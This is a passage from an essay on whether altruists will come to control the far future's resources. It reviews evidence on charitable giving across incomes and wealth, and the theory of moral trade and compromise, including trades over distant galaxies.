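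According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the people who end up owning the world will be patient, but they will also have started out rich, stuck to their plans and taken the right amount of risk. The right amount is close to what investors would take under the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything, given enough time.

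Linear preferences would make a very rich altruist give almost everything away, but they could also make that person less likely to stay rich. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of tripling the stake and a 50% chance of losing it. It returns 1.5 times the stake on average, so someone who cares only about the expected amount of good would bet everything every time. After ten rounds, they would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left. An investor who followed the Kelly rule would stake a quarter of their wealth each time and never lose everything. Altruists could avoid ruin by spreading their money over many independent gambles, but not when a single shock hits all their investments together.

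It is also unclear whether altruists save more. In a passage quoted in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, the economist Robin Hanson calculates that a 2% annual return over 12,000 years would multiply an investment by a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros), even after allowing for only a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone receives the money. He asks how people who are not eager to invest this way can claim to care about the distant future. They might reply that they doubt any fund could survive that long without being stolen, taxed away or diverted, or that they see better ways to help, such as preventing a catastrophe now. Both replies are reasonable, but they also mean that caring about the future does not reliably lead people to accumulate wealth.

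Even if altruists save more, their share of wealth may grow too slowly to matter much. Forethought points out that this would be the case if people make the most important decisions soon and those decisions become permanent. In the example above, altruists who start with 1% of wealth would own only about 2% after 20 years of 10% returns. Very high returns would make their share grow faster, but the technology that produced those returns might also bring the permanent decisions forward.

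Altruists could in principle benefit from such a lock-in by making their own values permanent before others overtake them. *Should we expect the future to be good* argues that this defence of Christiano's view is doubtful because it assumes that altruists would act first and that the values they locked in would be good.

Governments could also stop patient people from gaining an ever larger share of wealth. Trammell and Patel discuss a progressive tax on capital and a minimum rate of spending, either of which would slow the growth of the largest fortunes, whether their owners were saving for monuments or for other people's happiness. They think that if governments permanently capped the ratio between the highest and the median income, influence could pass to the people who had the most children.

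## What giving by rich and poor people shows

In the model from the previous section, wealth raises the altruistic share only if selfish spending loses value faster than altruistic spending. Data on giving can show whether the share rises with wealth among people alive today.

Two figures come up often in this debate, one for typical households and one for billionaires. The typical American household put 3.1% of its spending into gifts and charity in 2019, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics data that Barnett uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill, at Forethought, put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% real return on that wealth would bring in $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

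Six percent is not much more than three, considering how much richer billionaires are. Moorhouse and MacAskill take their figure as weak evidence that even vast increases in wealth would not raise the altruistic share much, especially once technology offers more ways to spend money on oneself.

The first percentage is a share of what a household spends, but the second is a share of what billionaires would earn at an assumed rate of return, and they reinvest much of what they earn. If they spent $100 billion a year on themselves, their $50 billion of gifts would be a third of all their spending. The same gifts are only 0.3% of their wealth per year. The final altruistic share depends on what they or their heirs eventually do with the money they reinvest.

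"Gifts and charity" is also a broad category that can include presents to relatives. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, counted only donations to charities, not those to churches, schools or political groups. In US spending data for 32,090 households from 2005 to 2012, the average household gave 0.39% of its after-tax income, about an eighth of Barnett's figure.

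### Giving at different levels of income

The most detailed US evidence comes from a survey that interviewed the same 10,665 households every other year from 2000 to 2016. Using this survey, Meer and Priday (2021) found in *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions* that the average share given was roughly the same across income levels once they had dealt with a few extreme cases. Econofact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020), a summary of the same research, puts the share between 1.44% and 2.01% in every income group. Households in the top group, which earned $414,400 a year on average, gave 16 times as much money as those in the bottom group, after adjusting for age, education and other traits.

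The survey includes only two observations of households with incomes above $2 million, so it provides almost no evidence about the very rich. Tax data fill part of the gap. Americans who earned between $2 million and $5 million gave 3.44% of their income on average, and those who earned $10 million or more gave about 8.6%.

| Group | What counts as giving | Average share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
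| German households, 2009 | All donations, as a share of after-tax income | 0.41% | Korndörfer and colleagues |
| US households, 2005–2012 | Donations to charities only, as a share of after-tax income | 0.39% | Korndörfer and colleagues |
| US households, 2000–2016 | Religious and secular donations, as a share of income | 1.44–2.01% | Econofact |
| US incomes of $2–5 million | Donations in tax data | 3.44% | Econofact |
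| US incomes of $10 million or more | Donations in tax data | about 8.6% | Econofact |
| Billionaires | Philanthropy, as a share of a notional 5% return | about 6% | Forethought |

The tax data seem to show the altruistic share rising at the top, but there are two reasons for caution. Taxable income leaves out gains on unsold stock, so a founder whose company doubles in value may report little income and appear very generous after a modest gift. Tax deductions also make giving cheaper for people who pay higher tax rates. The billionaires' 6% does not continue the upward trend, even though a 5% return on $1 billion is $50 million a year. But that figure is calculated from notional income, so we can't tell from it whether billionaires are less generous than people who are merely very rich.

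Wealth may matter more than income. According to The NonProfit Times' *Episode 27*, a podcast interview with Priday, Americans give about 2% of their income at most income levels, but the percentage rises with wealth. This rise fits the satiation argument better than the income data do. It may be partly because wealthy people give from their savings, which makes their gifts look large relative to one year's income.

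### The disputed U-shape

Many earlier studies found a U-shape, in which the poor and the rich give larger shares of their income than people in the middle. In US data from 2007 that Korndörfer and colleagues cite, households with an average income of $10,531 gave 4.3% of it, and those averaging $158,388 gave 2.1%. These averages cover only households that gave something.

Leaving out people who give nothing can reverse the result. Suppose 10 out of 100 poor households give 5% of their income, 80 out of 100 rich households give 2%, and the rest give nothing. Poor donors give a larger share than rich donors, but the average poor household gives 0.5% and the average rich household gives 1.6%. Korndörfer and colleagues found a similar pattern in Germany and the United States. Among donors, the share given fell and then rose as social class increased, though the rise was slight in the United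 States. When they included all households, the share rose with class in both countries. They measured class by combining income with education and, in Germany, job prestige.

A few unusual households also have a large effect on the estimates. Before Meer and Priday corrected for them, households with incomes of up to $11,200 appeared to give away more than 33% of their income. Some of these households were poor, but others were rich retirees with large savings and little income. In separate data on 16,442 US households, the U-shape was real but came almost entirely from the 5% of households that gave at least a tenth of their after-tax income. Those households can be treated as outliers when describing a typical household, but if a small minority always gives a tenth or more, that minority could provide much of the altruistic share in the future too.

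Hargaden and Duquette (2023), in *The U-Shaped Charitable-Giving Curve*, tested whether the pattern was just a statistical mistake. They worked with a real charity, assigned people at random to positions in an income distribution, and told them where they stood. People at the bottom and the top gave larger shares than people in the middle. Because the positions were random, differences in character cannot explain the result, which suggests that people respond partly to their relative position. If so, making everyone a million times richer might change giving less than comparisons between today's rich and poor suggest, because everyone's relative position would stay the same.

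*Investigating the U-Shaped Charitable Giving Profile Using Register-Based Data* (2018) matched Danish income records to actual donations and found that richer donors gave a much smaller share of their income. The study explains this partly by a "standard of giving", a shared sense of how much it is normal to give. If everyone thinks €20 is the right amount for a doorstep collector, someone with ten times another person's income gives a tenth of the share. Dutch survey data from 2003 show a similar pattern. Customs like these could keep the altruistic share low for some time after people become rich, though customs also change.

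### Whether richer people are less kind

Psychologists have also disputed whether wealth makes people care less about others. In *Having less, giving more* (2010), Paul Piff and colleagues reported four studies in which people from lower social classes gave more points to a stranger in a game, thought people should donate a larger part of their salaries, trusted others more and were more willing to help a stranger in the laboratory. The researchers attributed these differences to compassion and egalitarian values. If they were right, greater wealth might reduce the weight people give to others, which is fixed in the previous section's model.

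The four studies had only 81 to 155 participants each, and later, larger studies mostly disagree with them. Korndörfer and colleagues ran eight tests on large national and international samples, covering donations, volunteering, everyday help and a trust game. They mostly found that people of higher class did more for others, and never found the reverse. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) tested 35 claims about social class on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. About half of the claims held up, but none of the three about ethical or generous behaviour did. In most of the countries, people of higher class were slightly less willing to deceive someone in an imaginary negotiation.

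The largest summary of this research, *Social class and prosociality* (2025) by Junhui Wu and colleagues, combined 471 studies with 2.34 million participants from 60 societies. People of higher class were slightly more prosocial (inclined to help others), with a correlation of 0.065, so class accounts for less than half a percent of the variation between people. The link was stronger for acts that required giving something up (0.079) than for stated intentions (0.039). In *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, Wu (2025) attributes this to ability, arguing that people of different classes want to help about equally, but helping is easier for those with more to spare. NDTV's *Can Money Buy Morality?* reports a similarly modest link in a separate study of more than 80,000 people in 76 countries.

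Wu and colleagues also found that the link almost disappeared when nobody was watching, falling to 0.016. If this is right, it matters a great deal for the altruistic share, because people who give for praise may stop when praise no longer depends on giving. But only a few of the studies compared public and private behaviour. Batruch and colleagues tested this directly by asking people to share raffle-style tickets either in public or in private, and found little sign that class affected public and private giving differently.

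*Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) describes a Dutch field experiment that measured private behaviour without asking anyone to take part. The researchers deliberately misdelivered letters to 180 rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with about €27,000. Each see-through envelope held a card from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either cash or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. Rich households returned 81% of the letters, and poor ones returned 38%.

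The researchers included the transfer card, which was useless to anyone but the intended recipient, because a poor household has more reason to keep cash. Rich households still returned 86% of the letters with a card, and poor households 48%. Poor households returned fewer letters the more weeks had passed since payday, so financial pressure explained part of the remaining gap. After the researchers accounted for this and for the distance to a mailbox, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a letter with a card. To check whether the post was losing letters, the researchers also sent 85 straight to the right address, and only one went missing.

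Returning a letter takes about three minutes, so this experiment shows that rich people are willing to do a small favour, but not that they would give up much of their wealth. Cost affects even small favours. *Human altruistic tendencies vary* reports another lost-letter experiment, in which people returned about half as many letters when they probably had to buy a stamp.

If Wu is right that poorer people help less because helping is a greater burden for them, greater wealth should make people more helpful until nobody feels financial pressure. The explanation gives no reason to expect a further rise after that. Rich Dutch households may already have reached that point, because their helpfulness didn't change with the time since payday.

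Inequality could also affect how generous rich people are, which matters because control of distant galaxies might be extremely unequal. Some psychologists proposed that rich people are less generous only where inequality is high. *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?* tested this with two surveys across many countries and found no support. *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* found the opposite. Neither paper covers inequality so extreme that a few people own nearly everything.

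### What happens when people become richer

Comparisons between rich and poor people can mislead because people who become rich may have been different from the start. For example, a generous person might choose a poorly paid job, while someone who wants money above all else might build a company.

One way around this is to follow the same household over time. Econofact reports that when a household's income rises from $60,000 to $70,000 (about 17%), it gives about 26% more. When its wealth rises from $150,000 to $200,000 (a third), it gives 9.8% more. The income figure suggests that the altruistic share rises as people earn more. But if giving grew that fast at every level, a household with ten times the income would give about three times the share, and the same survey shows no difference nearly that large between income groups. A rise in pay may also come with other changes, such as moving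 to a richer neighbourhood where people expect larger donations.

Lottery wins are better evidence of how money affects giving, because luck decides who wins. *Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving* (Geys and Sørensen, 2025) used Norwegian government records of lottery wins between 1993 and 2021. Small wins made no meaningful difference to giving. After wins of more than $10,000, people were more likely to donate and gave more money. Donors also gave a larger share of their annual income, and all of these effects lasted.

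This is the best evidence that extra wealth itself can raise the share people give. But some of the rise may come from measuring donations against annual income. A prize raises the winner's income once but can pay for extra donations for many years, so donations can grow as a share of annual income without growing as a share of the winner's wealth. Even a large lottery prize is tiny compared with the gains in wealth that matter here.

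In two experiments, researchers tracked what people did with money they were given. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, a pair of wealthy donors gave 200 people in three poor and four rich countries $10,000 each. On average, recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. Those donations were about 17% of the money, several times the share of income that households usually give.

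The rules of the experiment probably encouraged giving. According to Big Think, the researchers recruited people through TED and required them to spend all the money within three months, without saving or investing any of it. Half of them also had to post about their spending on social media. A person with a galaxy would face no such deadline, and saving is one of the main things rich people do with money. Much of the $6,400 may also have gone to family and friends, who would need only a small part of a galaxy.

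*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* tested whether the share people give changes with the size of the prize. Participants had to promise part of a possible lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000, with about 170 people at each level. When the prize was larger, people promised more money but a smaller share of the prize. Promises to give everything, the most common choice in experiments of this kind, disappeared when the prize was €1,000. People still promised about 20% of that prize, which was roughly a month's pay for people their age.

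These experiments suggest that people give away unexpected money more freely than earnings, but give a smaller fraction of it as the sum grows. The first pattern could raise the altruistic share if people came to own galaxies through an AI boom and saw this as luck, while the second could lower it. The stakes rose 200-fold, from €5 to €1,000, and nobody knows whether the fraction would keep falling at far larger sums or settle near 20%.

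### Money left at death and promises to give

Figures for annual giving don't include money that people leave to charity when they die. *Patterns of Giving by the Wealthy* compared the estates of rich Americans who died in 2007 with their tax returns for the previous five years. Most left nothing to charity. Those who did left, on average, many times what they had given over those five years, even though giving earlier would almost always have lowered their total tax bill. In 2023, Americans left about $43 billion to charity in their wills, nearly four times as much as in 1983 after adjusting for inflation.

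These delays suggest that many people who want their money to do good also want to keep it while they are alive, whether for security, status or control. Barnett cites a 2023 Forbes count in which the 400 richest Americans had given away about $250 billion over their lives, less than 6% of their combined wealth at the time. Many had also promised to give away most of their fortunes after death, but Barnett doubts that bequests are much evidence of altruism, because the dead have no selfish use for money.

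Barnett's doubt goes slightly too far, since people can also leave money to their children, and most of the rich Americans in the 2007 estate data left nothing to charity. But bequests are a poor guide to a future in which people live for millions of years. If rich people give their money away because they are going to die, people who don't die may keep it. The best evidence would then be what people give while they still have other uses for the money, which looks like the smallest part of their giving.

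Even a sincere promise made before a fortune arrives may have little effect if the person or company that made it can change the terms later. In the debate about *Aligned AI is dual use technology*, one commenter said OpenAI had in effect committed its largest profits to the public, because at that time it capped its investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Barnett replied that OpenAI had already changed its rules so that the cap would double every four years. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would become about 3,200 times in 20 years. Barnett also expected investors to look for a way around the cap as the company came closer to reaching it.

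### Taxes as shared giving

People help strangers through taxes as well as private donations. Taxes pay for benefits, health care and foreign aid, and voters who support this spending may do so out of concern for others. If a household pays a third of its income in tax, and a tenth of that tax helps strangers it wants to support, it gives about 3.3% of its income through the state, which is more than American households typically donate.

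It is hard to say how much of this is altruism. A worker who supports unemployment benefits may want to help the unemployed or to be insured against losing their own job. Some taxpayers oppose the spending and pay only because the law makes them. Foreign aid is clearer evidence of altruism, because the recipients cannot vote in the donor country and will probably never pay anything back. Factory-farmed animals and people who do not yet exist cannot vote either, so they depend on voters' concern for them.

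Korndörfer and colleagues expected that Germans might see little need to donate, because taxes and compulsory insurance already pay for welfare and a church tax supports the main churches. Yet German households gave an average of 0.41% of their after-tax income, close to the 0.39% that American households gave to charities. The comparison is rough because the German figure includes church collections, while the American figure excludes religious giving. Still, it does not suggest that a large welfare state eliminates private giving. If private giving adds to tax-funded welfare rather than replacing it, counting only donations understates how much people do for others.

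Taxes also differ from donations in who decides. When everyone has a vote, a majority can make the rich pay for things they would not choose to fund. The altruistic share of a society could therefore be much higher than the share its richest members would give voluntarily. This source of altruism would largely disappear if a few people controlled the future and nobody could tax them.

### How well people aim their gifts

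Even an accurate figure for giving would be a poor measure of how much good it does. According to Econofact, poorer American households give 43% to 55% of their donations to religious purposes, and the richest households in the survey give 32% to 39%. The richest group gives almost three times as much to religion as to the arts and education combined. People across the income range support broadly similar causes, so there is little sign that they choose very different ones as they get richer.

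Some religious giving helps the poor, but some pays for the donor's own congregation, including its building and pastor. That spending is closer to club dues than to help for strangers. As for secular giving, *Aligned AI is dual use technology* claims that the median American gives nothing to projects against global poverty, and that this holds even among people who earn far more than average.

The value of a small altruistic share depends on what altruists spend it on. If people give 2% of their resources and a tenth of that goes to the best available projects, those projects get only 0.2% of people's resources. If all of it went to those projects, the same amount of giving would do up to ten times as much good. Choosing better projects could therefore matter as much as a large rise in giving.

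Giving data also don't show which donors are attached to a particular cause, such as food banks, and which would switch to something stranger and better if an AI adviser convinced them. Forethought suspects that most people today would either reject the idea of following their own more reflective judgement or assume that it would leave their views much the same. If so, better advice would improve most donors' giving only within the causes they already like.

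### People a million times richer

The household survey compares incomes that differ by a factor of a few dozen. Adding billionaires extends the range to a factor of several thousand. Future owners of galaxies could be far richer, so any forecast of their giving has to go well beyond the data.

The result depends almost entirely on which data the forecast starts from. If a typical member of the second-highest income group in the US tax data earns $3 million, that person gives about $103,000. In the highest group, which earns above $10 million, the average gift of $2.6 million implies an income of about $30 million. Giving therefore rises about 25-fold between the two groups, while the money people keep rises about 9.5-fold. In the model from the previous section, this corresponds to a γ about 1.4 times as large as η. If this pattern continued, people earning a million times as much as the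 highest group would give away more than 90% of their income.

The household survey leads to the opposite forecast. If people give about 2% at every level of income, they will still give about 2% when they are a million times richer. Both calculations treat everything people don't give away as selfish spending, and both assume that a pattern seen over a small range continues beyond it. Neither assumption is safe, and there are no observations of people that rich to test the forecasts against.

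One commenter on lc's *Aligned AI is dual use technology* objected that it extrapolated pessimistically from one or two orders of magnitude of wealth to perhaps 40. lc replied that billionaires provide evidence over a much wider range and still seem mostly selfish. lc added that they give so little even though many expect to die within a few decades and cannot use their fortunes to live much longer. People who could buy more life would have another selfish use for their money. The commenter thought this would make little difference unless people wanted to live for more than 10<sup>30</sup> years in total, counting copies living at the same time.

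Today's billionaires may also be unusual. Many got rich because they wanted money or success more than others did, and kept investing when they could have stopped. If AI made everyone rich, the typical owner of a galaxy would be more like a typical person today, and nobody has observed how typical people respond to great wealth. Lottery winners are more like typical people, but their prizes are far too small to buy everything they want for themselves.

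Greenblatt guesses that humans would spend 10–20% of resources well. That is higher than most of the shares of income people give today, and spending money well is harder than giving it. For individual giving alone to reach his range, billionaires would have to give more than their current 6%, and nearly all of that giving would have to go to good projects. The Norwegian lottery results give some reason to expect a rise. The windfall experiments show that many ordinary people will give away nearly a fifth of an unexpected sum, at least when it is worth about a month's pay. But Danish donors give a smaller share as they get richer, and many wealthy people keep their money until they die.

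On average, people at every income level give something to strangers, and much larger samples have not supported the claim that wealth makes people less willing to help. If billions of humans shared control of the future, they would therefore probably spend something on altruism, unless their values changed a great deal. Current giving can't show whether they would spend 1% of their resources this way or most of them.

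## Moral trade between people with different values

Altruists who own only 1% of the future's resources might still influence what happens to the other 99%. Other people will own things that altruists care about far more than the owners do, and altruists can trade for them. If such trades are common, altruists' initial share is a poor guide to how much they eventually get.

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because farmed animals suffer, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but giving up meat would be only a small inconvenience to him. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year to fight it. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria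 will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Without changing each other's minds, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to poor people by changing his diet, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

People can also trade when they take opposite sides on the same issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the charities are equally effective, the gifts cancel out. Both people like Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead. They could still agree if each thought their own side's charity was twice as effective as the other's. Each would then think the two original gifts had the same net effect as giving $500 to their own side, and should prefer the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side.

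Only one side of a moral trade needs a moral motive. Victoria could pay strangers to stop eating meat, an arrangement Ord calls mixed moral trade. Mixed trade may matter most for the far future, because it lets altruists trade with people who are entirely selfish.

### Ordinary trade, meeting halfway and extortion

Not every exchange between people with moral aims is a moral trade. If one charity swaps a car for another charity's help with its website, both do more good, but they trade because they need different things. Krzysztof Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, defines moral trade more narrowly than Ord does. He imagines a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts so that each can keep their holy days. Pelc counts this as ordinary trade because, although their beliefs differ, neither wants to change how the other behaves.

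Moral trade also differs from compromising on a single issue. If Victoria and Paul had compromised only on meat, he would eat it every other day and get nothing in return. By bringing in a second issue, they found a deal that both preferred to no deal.

Ord states the condition more exactly. Each party scores every option by their own moral view, including the default, which is what would happen without a trade. A deal has to score higher than the default for at least one party and no lower for the other. Ideally, no further change would raise one party's score without lowering the other's.

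Sometimes no simple option meets this condition. Suppose two people plan to spend an afternoon on separate projects, and each scores that outcome 5. If they work together on one person's project, its owner scores the result 10 and the other person scores it 4. Neither will agree to join the other, but both should agree to toss a coin to choose the project, which gives each an expected score of 7. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could redirect some of their charitable giving to the other's favourite cause.

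The default also separates trade from extortion. If Alice will mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, Bob may prefer paying to seeing her do it, but he is worse off than if she had never made the threat. The two can be hard to tell apart. Ord worries that someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks this could destroy much of the benefit of moral trade in some areas, but would not make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that they believed did more harm than good. The section "Threats, concentrated power and other ways trade can fail" covers the more serious cases.

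### Whether the other side will keep its word

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, which he divides into two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Victoria cannot watch everything Paul eats, but she can check on him now and then, and each can end the deal if the other cheats. They could also deposit money that either would forfeit by cheating.

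Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done their part without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gets nothing in return, and Paul may not know what he would have done. A contract can't solve this, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Ord thinks short deals between people who know each other well are the safest. He doubts that moral trade could ever produce gains as large as those from ordinary trade, partly because buyers in ordinary trade don't have to wonder whether they would have got the goods for free.

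Total utilitarians have particular trouble making deals that depend on trust. Ord notes that under most theories that judge acts only by their results, people should break a deal once they have received what they were promised, if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not harm anyone's reputation. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong is a safer partner.

Pelc models the temptation to cheat. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give to their party or to a public park. Each gains γ units of value for every dollar their own party receives, loses γ for every dollar the other party receives, and gains α for every dollar the park receives. If both give to their parties, the gifts cancel and each gets 0. If both give to the park, each gets 200α. But someone who secretly gives to their party while the other gives to the park gets 100γ + 100α, which is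 more than 200α if γ > α. So people who care more about politics than parks are tempted to cheat, even though both would do better if neither cheated than if both did.

In 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans about a deal like this, with the money going to a charity they had chosen instead of the park. About 86% said they would redirect a donation to a party if someone on the other side did the same, and 73% said they would do so with a donation for or against abortion rights. When asked for their main reservation, 27% of those asked about party donations and 23% of those asked about abortion donations chose distrust of the other person. The donations were hypothetical, and people with strong views, who are the most likely to donate, were less willing to agree.

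Attempts to arrange moral trades have had mixed results. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped thousands of people offer to swap votes with people in other states. For example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match opposing political donations and send the money to charity, but it never carried out a trade. Ord suspects that unresolved legal questions stopped it, but Pelc reports that the regulator eventually approved the plan and that the project lacked money.

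Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to remove some of these obstacles. AI delegates could spend vast amounts of time looking for deals that help both sides, and AI could make contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would solve the problem of factual trust but not counterfactual trust, because people would still have a reason to pretend they had planned to use a galaxy badly so that altruists would pay them to use it well.

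### Whether trade corrupts moral motives

In some moral theories, the worth of an act depends partly on its motive. If Victoria gives to the poor only because Paul has stopped eating meat, her gift may have little or no moral worth. Ord replies that Paul's act of persuading her could still have worth, and that it would be puzzling if a world in which poor people get help were no better under such a theory. Societies also routinely give people selfish reasons to behave well, for example by threatening murderers with prison. Aristotle thought people become just by doing just things, even if they begin for the wrong reasons. On that view, years without meat might make Paul more compassionate.

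Another objection is that people shouldn't bargain over their principles. In Pelc's survey, 14% of people who considered the party deal and 17% of those who considered the abortion deal gave this as their main reservation. A further 4% and 12%, respectively, said they would be betraying their beliefs. Some participants first read about how members of Congress trade votes, which made them less willing to agree, especially those who judge acts by duty more than by results. Pelc had expected the reading to make moral trade seem normal.

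Pelc also describes how someone who judges actions by duty could defend moral trade. Both sides choose freely, so each respects the other's ability to reason and decide, and each helps the other act better by that person's own moral standards.

The motive hardly matters to a total utilitarian, but altruists will have fewer deals to make if many owners refuse to bargain on principle. Brian Tomasik notes in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that offering money for something sacred can make people less willing to give it up, though they may accept another sacred thing in exchange. An altruist who wants a galaxy that its owners consider holy might therefore do better to offer protection for a second holy place instead of money.

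### Compromise instead of a fight for control

Tomasik mainly argues that rivals for control of the future should often make a deal instead of fighting until one side takes everything. He imagines two groups racing to build the first AI powerful enough to decide what happens to all reachable resources. One group, the deep ecologists, wants to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. The other, the animal welfarists, wants to end that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. Each group has a 50% chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to a group and defeat is worth 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

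Now suppose they make a deal. The welfarists remove 60% of the animals that suffer, starting with those that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They keep some members of every species, and they add lifelike robots and simulated wildlife designed not to suffer. If each group considers the deal 60% as good as victory, each gets 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

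The extra 10 points come from diminishing returns. Each group can satisfy its strongest wishes first, and some of those wishes require little sacrifice from the other group. Neither group has to respect the other's values. The terms may also be unfair, because Tomasik expects each side's share to depend on its power, particularly its chance of winning a fight.

People who want few resources gain the most from avoiding a fight over them. Someone who wants one immortal copy of themselves has almost no chance of winning a fight for the universe, but a deal that gives them a tiny share of it satisfies them almost completely.

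A few agents would still rather fight than compromise. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give them only a quarter of the greatest possible value, while a 50% chance of getting all of it has an expected value of half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. People with linear preferences for incompatible things are a more common problem. If one person wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, dividing the matter in proportion to their chances of winning gives each the same expected value as gambling for all of it at those odds. They gain from compromise only by avoiding the costs of a fight.

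### How a minority could get most of the galaxies

The gains can be much larger if one side is easily satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people hold a satiable view on which common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future, while a smaller group is total utilitarian. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group then gets a future nearly as good as possible by its own standards.

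Suppose the utilitarians start with 1% of every galaxy, and the majority, which cares only about the Milky Way, has the other 99%. The utilitarians trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of the other 20 billion galaxies. The majority now has all of the Milky Way. The utilitarians' share of all galaxies grows nearly a hundredfold without anyone becoming more generous, and by their standards the value of the future rises from 0.01 to almost 1.

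Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He could buy most of them with a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money than their coins.

Several kinds of difference could make such deals possible:

- **Location.** Some groups may care especially about our own solar system, while others don't mind where their resources are.
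- **Timing.** Some may want goods soon, perhaps to help people who are alive now, while others are happy to wait for billions of years.
- **Risk.** Aliens may already have settled a distant galaxy, and even a very advanced civilisation might not be able to find out in advance. Some groups will accept that risk more readily than others.
- **Type of resource.** Some may want rocky planets to live on, or beautiful regions to preserve, while others want stars for energy.

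In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought expects people whose preferences have diminishing returns to trade away most of their resources to people with linear preferences, because the two groups have different attitudes to risk. The first group would give up uncertain claims to distant galaxies in return for safe resources near Earth.

The galaxy deal depends on the majority having no other use for distant galaxies. If people in the majority also want monuments or millions of copies of themselves, the utilitarians have to offer them more than those uses are worth to them, with only 1% of the resources. The majority must also be willing to tolerate what the utilitarians build. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who needs only their own "neck of the woods" to be as they want it, as long as the rest of the universe contains nothing morally repugnant.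 Such a person might give up distant galaxies for little in return, but would probably attach conditions.

Ord notes that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who make the trade, so it may not improve the world. He thinks it will usually help by other standards too, because he expects most people's moral views to cluster near the moral truth, if there is one.

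### Hybrid goods and the twofold limit

When both sides always want more resources, neither will give up its share for little in return. They can still both gain if they find a hybrid good, a single use of resources that is good according to two or more value systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, one group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. They could fill all their galaxies with beings who are both very blissful and very wise, instead of dividing the galaxies between them.

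Ord's examples work for a similar reason, since Paul can avoid meat and give to the poor at the same time. Pelc describes an extreme case in which each person cares about only one issue, different from everyone else's. With perfect trade, each person could get everyone else to behave as they wish on that issue, so they would all be as satisfied as if they had agreed from the start. Galaxies are different, because a star that powers one project usually can't power another, and only a hybrid good avoids this conflict.

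Two people can gain only a limited amount from trade. Suppose each owns a galaxy and has linear preferences, but one values bliss and the other values freedom. Without trade, each gets one galaxy's worth of value. If they design a society that is 99.999% as good as possible on both views and build it in both galaxies, each gets almost two galaxies' worth. They can't do better than double, because there are only two galaxies. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal for 100 different value systems, and such a good probably doesn't exist. Goods that everyone values a little could produce larger gains, as the next section explains.

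Two parties with unequal resources can gain by different amounts. If altruists own 10% of everything, a perfect hybrid would raise their score from 0.1 to 1, while the majority's would rise only from 0.9 to 1. The sum of the two scores still no more than doubles. The majority would refuse to put all its resources into any hybrid that it scored below 0.9. But both parties would accept a hybrid that the majority scored 0.95 and the altruists scored 0.3, which would triple the altruists' score.

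People might make this kind of deal over the treatment of digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, a minority that does care could bargain for large improvements, as long as these require little sacrifice from the majority.

Two parties with equal resources both gain from a hybrid only if each scores it above 0.5. Otherwise, they would do better by keeping their own galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear views will often be this compatible. If the best use of resources on each view is very specific, a mixture may score poorly on both.

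Views that sound alike may be especially hard to combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different gods, so no single act of worship satisfies both. Either could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with the other. Altruists could have the same problem. Two total utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best want the same stars, and either might make a better deal with someone who wants to live quietly on a rocky planet.

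Pelc sees a related problem in politics. As opinions on every subject line up with party loyalty, Democrats and Republicans have fewer issues that one side cares about a lot and the other hardly at all.

### How many rivals altruists would have

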